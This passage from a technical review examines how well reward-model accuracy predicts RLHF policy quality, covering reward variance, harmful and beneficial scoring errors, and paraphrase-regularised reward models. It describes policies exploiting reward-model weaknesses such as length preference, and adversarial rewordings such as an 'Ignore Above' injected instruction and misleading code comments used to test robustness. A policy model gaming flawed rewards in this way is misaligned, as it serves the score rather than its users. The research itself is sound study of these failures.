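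With nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The benchmark had an advantage because it used votes from the same website where the policies were later judged. The policies were also trained on a fixed set of answers written by the starting model, which leaves less room for overoptimisation than PPO does. Even so, four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the starting model, though by less than the margin of error.

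Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. For a regularised reward model, losing one point in every category may therefore matter less than a large loss in one.

*RM-Bench* separates the content of an answer from its style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. A pair is easy if the correct answer is more elaborate, normal if the styles match, and hard if the incorrect answer is more elaborate. The reward model with the best overall score got 89.0% of easy pairs right but only 46.6% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

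The test against trained policies covered only four reward models, which differed in their preference data. Benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Those p-values correspond to 12 data points, presumably one for each reward model in each of three subjects (maths, code and safety). But the three points from one reward model are not independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The analysis used hard pairs for maths and safety and normal pairs for code, so it doesn't establish that hard pairs predict policy quality better than easy ones, though that is plausible.

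Malik and colleagues made the largest comparison, for RewardBench 2. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, including maths, coding and factual questions. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The team used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many right that it made little difference which one was picked.

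They then trained the same starting policy, a version of the open model Tulu 3, by PPO against 17 reward models. The results depended heavily on how well the reward model matched the policy:

| Reward models | Number | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after PPO (54.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu 3, poor by design (reversed labels) | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
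| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, or with other prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

The nine matched reward models differed by up to almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them differed by at most 1.2 points. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. The three reward models built on Llama were the best of all 17 at best-of-16 selection, yet PPO against them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. This may be partly because reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did.

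The correlation in these scores depends heavily on which models are included. Across all 17, r is +0.72. Without the three models that were poor by design, it is −0.72. Among the nine matched models it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Each PPO score also comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so the scores don't show whether some policies would have deteriorated sooner than others.

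Malik and colleagues also provide some evidence against the accuracy paradox, because longer training of the reward model did not by itself harm the policy. Several of their nine matched reward models had trained for two or three passes over the data, and the policies trained on them were as good as the rest.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that general benchmarks predict the results of reinforcement learning poorly, and several report that tests resembling the task predict them better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' ratings, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version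 of RewardBench, explained less than 10%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its test of individual users' preferences correlates better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks do. In both cases, the benchmark reported to predict better was the paper's own.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. *R-Align* used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply.

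A generative reward model may prefer the right answer for the wrong reason, such as choosing a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare reward models' stated reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, the reasons didn't match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across seven reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts with both the right answer and matching reasons correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96).

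Much of that contrast comes from one reward model, RRM-32B, which led to a collapse that its accuracy did not predict. Among the other six reward models, accuracy was a reasonable guide to policy quality, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 calculated from the published scores.

Lai and colleagues also come close to a controlled test of a regulariser. They trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter network on the same preference pairs. One received a reward for every correct verdict, and the other only if its reasons also matched the reference explanation. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the first averaged 57.6 across eight tests, and the policy trained with the second averaged 59.7. With a 14-billion-parameter network the averages were 59.4 and 61.7, in the same order. The stricter rule excludes some ways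 of fitting the labels, as a regulariser does, but it also adds information from the reference explanations, which a simple penalty would not.

The table sets the main correlations side by side.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward models | Judge of the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | Gold model | 0.75 (Spearman) |
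| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10 | PPO | Gold model | 0.61 (Spearman) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Training on fixed pairs | Human votes | 0.77 |
| *RM-Bench* | 4 | PPO | Maths, code and safety tests | 0.55 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | −0.72 to +0.72, depending on the models included |
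| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |

As of late 2026, accuracy predicts best-of-n results well when the reward models vary widely in ability. For reinforcement learning, it identifies very bad reward models but is little help in ranking the decent ones.

### What the correlations imply for a regulariser

A regularised reward model and its unregularised counterpart share a base network and preference data, so neither matches the policy better than the other. Mismatches between reward model and policy caused the negative correlation in the RewardBench 2 experiments, so accuracy could be a better guide to policy quality within such a pair than across a leaderboard.

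The twins are also likely to be close in accuracy, however, and correlations shrink when the models under comparison are similar. If a group of models has only a fraction k of the original spread in accuracy, and the underlying relationship stays the same, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16 would fall to 0.40 among models with a quarter of the spread in accuracy. Even a high correlation across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a two-point difference in accuracy predicts a difference in policy quality.

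How a reward model loses accuracy also matters. In the label-flipping experiment, random error made the reward model worse, and the policy usually got worse too. None of these studies varied accuracy by using a regulariser to stop a reward model from using length, so their correlations across reward models can't show how that would affect the policy.

A weak correlation between accuracy and policy quality is also no argument for a regulariser that lowers accuracy. If the two were unrelated, a fall in accuracy would be no reason to expect either a better or a worse policy. If the policy will be trained by PPO, a two-point loss of accuracy is weak grounds for rejecting a regulariser. The loss deserves more weight for best-of-n, where accuracy has predicted results more reliably. In either case, the argument for the regulariser has to come from how it changes the scores, especially those of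 answers the policy is likely to produce.

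## Why can a less accurate reward model train a better policy?

A regulariser that only added random error, as in regressional Goodhart, would make a reward model less accurate and less useful. A less accurate reward model can train a better policy only if its scores have some advantage that pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Two papers from the same Princeton group describe such advantages for policy-gradient training. Razin and colleagues show that a policy learns slowly when its likely answers all receive similar scores, even if the scores rank them perfectly. Shang and colleagues show that some scoring errors don't harm the policy, and that a few speed up its training.

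### Reward variance

Policy-gradient training compares the scores of different answers to the same prompt. If those scores are almost equal, the policy has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues measure their spread by the reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var = E[(r(x, y) − V)²], with V = E[r(x, y)]

where y is an answer drawn from π and V is the average score of such answers. The same quantity is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently. Suppose that a policy writes two answers equally often. If a reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001. If it scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16, which is 1,600 times as large. Both reward models have the same accuracy.

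A simple policy shows why the variance limits the speed of learning. Give each possible answer its own adjustable number, called a logit, and make the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With a very small learning rate and no KL penalty, training changes each logit at the rate

d(logit of y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where t is training time. An answer's logit therefore rises if its score is above the policy's current average and falls if it is below. The average score itself rises at the rate

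dV/dt = Σ π(y)² (r(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r(y) − V)² = Var

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. So at any moment the average score can't rise faster than the reward variance.

A low variance at the start would matter little if it soon grew. Razin and colleagues rule this out for language models in general, by proving that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too. If the starting policy has average reward variance v over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

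C × v^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies it by ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, with or without a KL penalty. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs change with its weights. C shrinks with the square of the answer length, so for answers of several hundred tokens the bound is too loose to predict training time.

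The bound also works in only one direction, because high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. *MMR1* (2025), which uses reward variance to choose training prompts, proves a partial converse. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The paper extends the analysis to GRPO. But this improvement is in the training reward, which may differ from the true reward.

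### A perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slow

Since accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, a reward model with any accuracy can have a very low variance. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that, for any starting policy, any sufficiently modest gain in true reward, and any length of time, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the policy needs at least that long to achieve the gain. They also prove that the same policy can achieve the same gain under some almost completely inaccurate reward model in a time at most proportional to 1/π₀(y), where π₀(y) is the starting probability of one particular good answer y.

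The proof constructs both models. The accurate one ranks all answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The inaccurate one gives y a score of 1 and all other answers scores close to 0, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet the policy moves quickly to y because y scores much higher than every other answer.

The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, and either reward model can be the faster one, so the theorem doesn't imply that more accurate reward models are generally slower. It assumes exact gradients, a vanishingly small learning rate and the simple policy with one logit per answer. In a language model, answers share weights, so raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others.

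Multiplying scores by a large number spreads them out when they are too close together. This would work on the accurate model in the proof, and developers routinely rescale scores before training. But a single factor can't repair a reward model whose scores are well spread on some prompts and nearly flat on others. GRPO in its usual form corrects for this by dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation. When the variance is low, however, chance differences between sampled answers can dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling amplifies them too. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that multiplying the scores did not change their results.

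### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the gold model and labelled all the training pairs. The team trained five reward models on different mixes of answer pairs. The starting policy generated the pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

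The team built a sixth reward model by hand by multiplying the gold model's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This model still ranks every pair correctly but gives the policy almost no guidance on those prompts.

The team standardised each of the six reward models' scores over 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts, to put them on a common scale. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest arises because some prompts receive higher scores than others whatever the answer. A policy can't learn from that part, since it doesn't choose its prompts.

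| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Rank by gain in gold reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6 |
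| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

Only the ranks in the last column fit the published rank correlations. One epoch here covers half of the prompts. The team trained with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with those of the other answers to the same prompt, and ran it three times for each reward model.

After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. It did better than variance alone because variance ranked some less accurate reward models too high. The model with the highest variance produced only the third-largest gain, behind two with slightly lower variance and much higher off-policy accuracy. The flattened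 gold model produced a larger gain than the model trained on no on-policy pairs, which had almost three times the variance but ranked only 58.7% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold model itself. About a quarter of the variance in the gold model's rewards is between answers to the same prompt, compared with 31% to 63% for the five trained models.

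These correlations come from just six reward models. The 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and from −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.51. The flattened model, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance, is largely responsible for the negative correlation with on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gain depends on which reward models are compared.

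Variance and on-policy accuracy also rank the five trained models in the same order, with a correlation of 0.999 between them. The experiment can therefore separate their effects only through the flattened model, which no ordinary training run would produce. It confirms that low variance can cancel the benefit of perfect accuracy, but it provides little evidence of how often variance determines which of two normally trained reward models trains the better policy.

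In four more versions of the experiment, which used the smaller Pythia-1B, reward variance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in gold reward. Its correlation with the rise in the reward used for training was much higher, at 0.66 to 0.94. This fits the theory, in which the policy needs enough reward variance to change quickly, and accuracy determines the direction of the change. In one of the four versions, variance and on-policy accuracy did not rise together among the five trained reward models, and neither predicted the gain in gold reward well (correlations of 0.26 and 0.05). However, those models' variances were all between 0.685 and 0.755, so an effect of variance would have been hard to detect.

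Another version rescaled the reward models so that they all had the same average variance. The bound then no longer distinguishes between the models, yet their original variances still correlated at 0.94 with the rise in training reward. Something other than overall scale must therefore contribute, such as how unevenly a model's variance is distributed over prompts.

The advantage of the less accurate models is also temporary. With long enough training on an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner than it did with training on the gold model, and in some runs it fell. Models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this overoptimisation. Policies trained on accurate reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy. High reward variance is therefore most useful when training is short.

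### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Razin and colleagues show that, as a result, which reward model trains a policy faster can depend on the policy. In their example, answers a and b are both good. One reward model scores a as 1 and everything else as −1, and a second does the same for b. A policy that often writes a but almost never b learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second, because the second gives nearly all its answers the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes b but almost never a, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

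The effect also appeared with four public reward models. The table shows the gain in gold reward for three starting policies, each with about 1 billion parameters. "SFT" marks a policy that the team first fine-tuned on example answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B SFT | Llama-3.2-1B SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
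| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one of the three policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT and the worst for the Instruct version of the same network. For Pythia-1B, the differences between the top two reward models are within the variation across runs.

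High variance alone is not enough to train the best policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score each time. But it had the lowest on-policy accuracy, at 64% to 68%, and never produced the largest gain in gold reward.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance describes the overall spread of the scores. Shang and colleagues instead examine how a wrong score on a particular answer affects the policy. They use the equation for the logits given above, in which an answer's effect on the policy is its current probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. An error matters only to the extent that it changes these products.

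| Error | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | The policy is able to find it | Harmful: the policy can move to the bad answer |
| A bad answer scores above the policy's average but below the best answer | It starts out more probable than the best answer | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| An answer has a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | It is not the best answer | Usually benign |
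| A very improbable answer has a wrong score | Training is short enough | Benign |
| A mediocre answer has a low score | Its true reward is above the policy's average, and it starts out more probable than the best answer | Can be beneficial |

The first kind of error is the familiar cause of overoptimisation. The second is less obvious because the reward model still ranks the best answer first. The bad answer becomes more likely early in training because the policy generates it more often than the best answer, which may take a long time to become as likely.

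Scores below the average are usually harmless because the average score never falls when training follows the exact gradient. An answer that starts below the average therefore stays below it, and its own contribution to its logit is always negative. It makes little difference whether the reward model scores it −0.3 or −0.8. One exception is the best answer, which the policy needs to find. Another can arise when a low-scoring answer closely resembles high-scoring ones, because training on the high-scoring answers raises its probability too.

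The beneficial error helps for the same reason that the second harmful one hurts, which is that the policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer a low score keeps the policy from getting stuck on it.

### A worked example with three answers

Suppose that a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, each with its own logit.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Initial rate of change of logit, true scores | Erroneous score | Initial rate of change of logit, erroneous scores |
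|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.60 | 0 | −0.135 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Mediocre | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.096 | −0.1 | −0.040 |
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.039 | 1 | 0.049 |

With the true scores, the policy's average score is 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.225. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.35 × (0.5 − 0.225) = 0.096, and the best answer's at 0.05 × (1 − 0.225) = 0.039. The mediocre answer's score is closer to the average, but the policy produces that answer seven times as often, so its logit initially grows about 2.5 times as fast.

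Now suppose the reward model scores the mediocre answer −0.1. It then ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. The average score is now 0.015, so the mediocre answer's logit falls and only the best answer's logit rises.

At first this makes the policy slightly worse, because some of the probability that leaves the mediocre answer goes to the bad one. The true reward falls at a rate of 0.00075, whereas it rises at 0.029 when the policy is trained on the true scores. A numerical solution of the equations shows that the benefit comes later.

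| Training time | True reward, trained on true scores | True reward, trained on erroneous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The policy trained on the true scores stays near 0.5 for a long time, with about 80% of its probability on the mediocre answer. The policy trained on the erroneous scores overtakes it at about t = 15 and reaches 0.8 just before t = 20, while the policy trained on the true scores reaches 0.8 just before t = 40. A developer who stopped at t = 10 would conclude that the error was harmful.

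Starting variance can't explain this result, because it is higher under the true scores (0.087) than under the erroneous ones (0.053). The difference arises during training, when the variance under the true scores falls to about 0.05 as the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, while the variance under the erroneous scores rises above 0.25. Shang and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, where the true reward also starts with the higher variance and then loses it. Measuring variance only at the start of training can therefore lead to choosing the reward model that trains the policy more slowly.

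The benefit also doesn't require a wrong ranking. The mediocre answer's logit starts to fall once its score is below about 0.077. A score of 0.05 would keep all three answers in the right order and still avoid most of the delay. The policy benefits when the mediocre answer scores low relative to the policy's average, and a loss of accuracy is only one possible side effect.

The theorem of Shang and colleagues covers a more extreme case than this example. A mediocre answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best answer starts out improbable enough. If the best answer starts with probability p, the time to reach near-optimal reward is at least of order p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most of order p^(−1) under the erroneous one. Because the exponents are close, p must be about 8,000 times smaller for the guaranteed ratio between these times to double.

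The theorem's conditions are also narrow. With the rewards in the example, it would apply only if the best answer started with a probability below about 8 in a million and the bad answers together had no more than 5%. Simulations in the same paper suggest that the effect is more general. In these, a mediocre answer had a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 0.5, and the policy stalled on it even when the best answer started at 0.05 to 0.15. The stall lasted longer when the best answer's starting probability was lower.

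Similarity between answers can weaken or reverse the effect. The theorem assumes that training on one answer doesn't directly affect the logits of others. If the mediocre and best answers have similar internal representations, learning the mediocre one also helps the policy learn the best one, so giving the mediocre answer a low score may be harmful. A correct but terse explanation probably has much in common with a correct full one, so a reward model should not necessarily score the terse one low. If the representations of the mediocre and best answers point in opposing directions, the mediocre answer delays learning even more.

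### Evidence from language models

Shang and colleagues looked for the same trap in a real language model, using rewards that a program can compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two extra requirements. In one case, the reply had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only if the reply met both.

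With partial credit, the policy learned only the easier requirement. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, depending on whether it happened to produce enough fully correct replies early on. When the two requirements were about equally easy at the start, both rewards worked well. In some other cases with one easy and one hard requirement, partial credit was enough for the policy to learn both. It is therefore hard to predict when partial credit will keep a policy from learning the harder requirement, and removing partial credit risks the policy learning neither.

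For learned reward models, the team tested the theory indirectly by changing how accuracy counts mistakes. Harm-aware accuracy overlooks a wrong ranking if the rejected answer's score is below the policy's average score on that prompt. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the reward model passes if

r(x, b) < max{r(x, a), V̄(x)}

where V̄(x) is the average score of ten answers sampled from the starting policy. Ordinary accuracy has only r(x, a) on the right-hand side, so harm-aware accuracy is never lower. It forgives errors that are probably benign, but it can also forgive a serious one. If the preferred answer is the best available and scores below the average too, the policy won't learn it, yet the pair counts as a pass.

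The team trained four starting policies with each of 13 public reward models and measured the gain in gold reward. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each kind of accuracy and that gain, calculated from the published results. It also gives the regret, the percentage of the largest possible gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Starting policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Regret, ordinary accuracy | Regret, harm-aware accuracy |
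|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped with the two Llama policies and made almost no difference to the correlation for the other two. For OLMo, it led to a worse choice of reward model. With 13 reward models, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so even the improvement for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is uncertain. The two results of 0% regret are not independent, because selecting by harm-aware accuracy gave the same reward model for both Llama policies.

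For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures are nearly identical, probably because this policy has had no instruction training. It writes poor answers, so few of the rejected answers in the test pairs score below its average. Weighting each test pair by how probable its answers were under the policy did not consistently improve the predictions. Measuring either kind of accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the policy's training prompts gave negative correlations for the two Llama policies and OLMo, and a correlation of only about 0.18 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

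One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, the sixth-highest accuracy. OLMo gained more from it than from any other reward model. But Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct became much worse when trained with it. Its answers after training beat those of the starting policy on only 0.9% of prompts, according to a GPT-4 judge. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that policy was 85.0%, about average for the group. Neither measure predicted the failure, probably because both use a fixed set of answers that doesn't include the ones the policy later learned to write.

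### Consequences for a regularised reward model

Neither paper compares a regularised reward model with an otherwise identical unregularised one, so any conclusions about regularisers are inferred. The results suggest one way a regulariser can help the policy despite lowering the reward model's accuracy, and one way it can harm the policy without lowering accuracy.

A regulariser can help if it removes harmful errors and adds mostly benign ones. Suppose a policy often pads its answers, and an unregularised reward model scores the padded answers above the policy's average because they are long. A regulariser that discourages the reward model from using length could push those scores below the average, and the policy would stop padding. The reward model would become less accurate on pairs in which the longer answer is better, but this would do the policy little harm if the policy rarely produced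 the answers in those pairs or if they scored below the average anyway. If the regulariser instead made the reward model give low scores to the best answers because they are long, the policy would get worse.

A regulariser can do harm if it flattens the scores of answers the policy is likely to write, even if it keeps their order and so leaves accuracy unchanged. The flattened gold model is an extreme case, with perfect accuracy and almost no guidance on half the prompts. A penalty that shrinks all scores by the same factor is less of a concern, because standardising the scores undoes it. A penalty is more worrying if it shrinks the gaps between answers to the same prompt more than the differences between prompts, or if it flattens the scores on some prompts much more than on others. Razin and colleagues suggest the opposite, training reward models to leave a larger margin between preferred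 and rejected answers, but they did not test it.

Flattening isn't always harmful, though. Its effect depends on whether the best answer still scores well above the rest. In the three-answer example, lowering the mediocre answer's score from 0.5 to 0.05 brings the two most likely answers closer in score and reduces the starting variance from 0.087 to 0.046, yet it speeds up learning in the long run.

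A developer can check for flattening before training any policy by sampling about ten answers per prompt from the starting policy, for several hundred prompts, and scoring them with both reward models on a common scale. If the regularised model's scores have much lower variance within prompts, or almost no variance on a large share of them, the policy is likely to learn slowly. Checking for harmful errors is harder because it requires trustworthy judgements of the policy's own answers, particularly those that score above its average.

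### Why best-of-n is different

These arguments apply only to policy-gradient training. For best-of-n, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Such a model ranks the n candidates in the same order as the true reward, so it selects the best of them. The gaps between the scores don't affect which answer is selected, so a regulariser that flattens scores without changing their order has no effect on best-of-n.

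Errors that help policy-gradient training can do harm in best-of-n selection. In the three-answer example, the erroneous reward model, like the accurate one, picks the best answer whenever it is among the candidates. But when the candidates are a mixture of bad and mediocre answers, it picks a bad one. With four candidates, the average true reward is 0.53 under the accurate model and 0.19 under the erroneous one, which is below the policy's 0.23 without selection. With 16 candidates, the averages are 0.78 and 0.56. The policy can't recover from the error as it does in training, because best-of-n leaves its probabilities unchanged.

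## What happens when a reward model is trained to ignore rewording?

A reward model should give an answer nearly the same score after someone rephrases it, if the meaning and style stay the same, but leading reward models often don't. *reWordBench* applies 28 transformations that change the text of RewardBench pairs but not which answer is better. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the prompt in a simple letter cipher. Others imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typos, and the rest target maths, code or safety. Wu and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, then one of the top models on RewardBench, from 83% to 68%. The smaller Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from 93% to 22% on Python pairs when every line of the correct program ended in the comment "# bad" and every line of the wrong one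 in "# good".

The team then trained a reward model with regularisation to make it less sensitive to rewording, and compared it with a standard one trained from the same network on the same data. They measured both the accuracy of each model and the quality of the answers chosen with it, which few studies do. The regularised model was less accurate in every section of RewardBench, but the answers chosen with it won more often.

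### The paraphrase penalty

These reward models learned from ratings of single answers instead of preference pairs. The training set, HelpSteer2, rates each answer on five qualities. The network predicts all five, and a weighted sum of the predictions is the final score. For simplicity, let s be a single rating, r(x, y) the score of answer y to prompt x, and y′ a paraphrase of y, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote. The loss for one answer is

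loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term measures how far the score is from the rating. The second is the penalty, which is zero when both versions of the answer get the same score, even if that score is wrong. The coefficient α sets the penalty's weight, like λ in the general formula, and is 10 in the main runs.

Suppose an answer has a rating of 3, and the reward model scores the original 2.8 and the paraphrase 2.2. The first term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 10 × 0.6² = 3.6, so the loss is 3.64. If the model instead scored both versions 2.5, the loss would be 0.25, although the original's score would be further from its rating. With α at 10, the network fits the ratings somewhat less closely but scores an answer and its paraphrase more consistently.

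A simpler way to use the same paraphrases is to add them as ordinary training examples with the original's rating:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

In the example, this loss is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 for scores of 2.8 and 2.2, and 0.50 if both scores are 2.5. The loss encourages consistency only indirectly, by pulling both scores towards the rating.

An idealised model shows how much the two losses differ. In it, the score is the sum of a part that depends on content and an unrelated part that depends on wording, and paraphrasing replaces the wording with a random draw from the same distribution. If ordinary training gives wording a weight of b, adding paraphrases as data reduces that weight to b/2, and the penalty reduces it to b/(1 + 2α). When α is 10, the penalty reduces it to b/21, about 5% of the original weight.

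Real paraphrases change less than this. Llama was instructed to maintain the style, so its paraphrases probably keep most of an answer's formatting and length. The penalty therefore does little to stop a reward model from favouring long answers.

A paraphrase can also introduce a mistake, which the penalty then teaches the reward model to overlook. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that 39 of 40 answers paraphrased by GPT-4.1 were judged valid in a manual check. The exception was a response to a prompt with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country. A second language model flagged 9 of 400 paraphrases as possibly invalid. Wu and colleagues used a different paraphraser and report only small-scale manual checks, so their error rate is unknown.

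### Accuracy on original and altered pairs

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. "Altered" averages over all the transformations that apply to a section.

| RewardBench section | Pairs | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| Chat | Altered | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | Original | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 |
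| Chat Hard | Altered | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | Original | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| Safety | Altered | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | Original | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning | Altered | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The average loss, weighted by the number of pairs in each section, is about 3.2 points, which is more than three standard errors even if the accuracies with and without the penalty are treated as coming from separate samples. On the altered pairs, the penalty raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three sections and lowered it by 2.2 points in Safety. Adding paraphrases to the training data had a similar but weaker effect in most cases, as the idealised model would predict.

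The team also trained models with other values of α and tested them on a transformation called "Ignore Above", which adds the preferred answer before the prompt, along with an instruction to ignore it.

| α | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy under "Ignore Above" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5 | 28.2 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 37.0 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 82.6 | 65.8 |
| 20 | 80.2 | 72.0 |

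All five regularised models were 2.2 to 5.3 points less accurate on the original pairs than the standard one, so the drop in accuracy at α = 10 is unlikely to come from one unusual run. But accuracy didn't fall steadily as α rose. It was 2.5 points higher at α = 5 than at α = 3, so differences of that size between single runs may be due to chance. All five models were also compared with the same standard model, which may have come from a lucky run.

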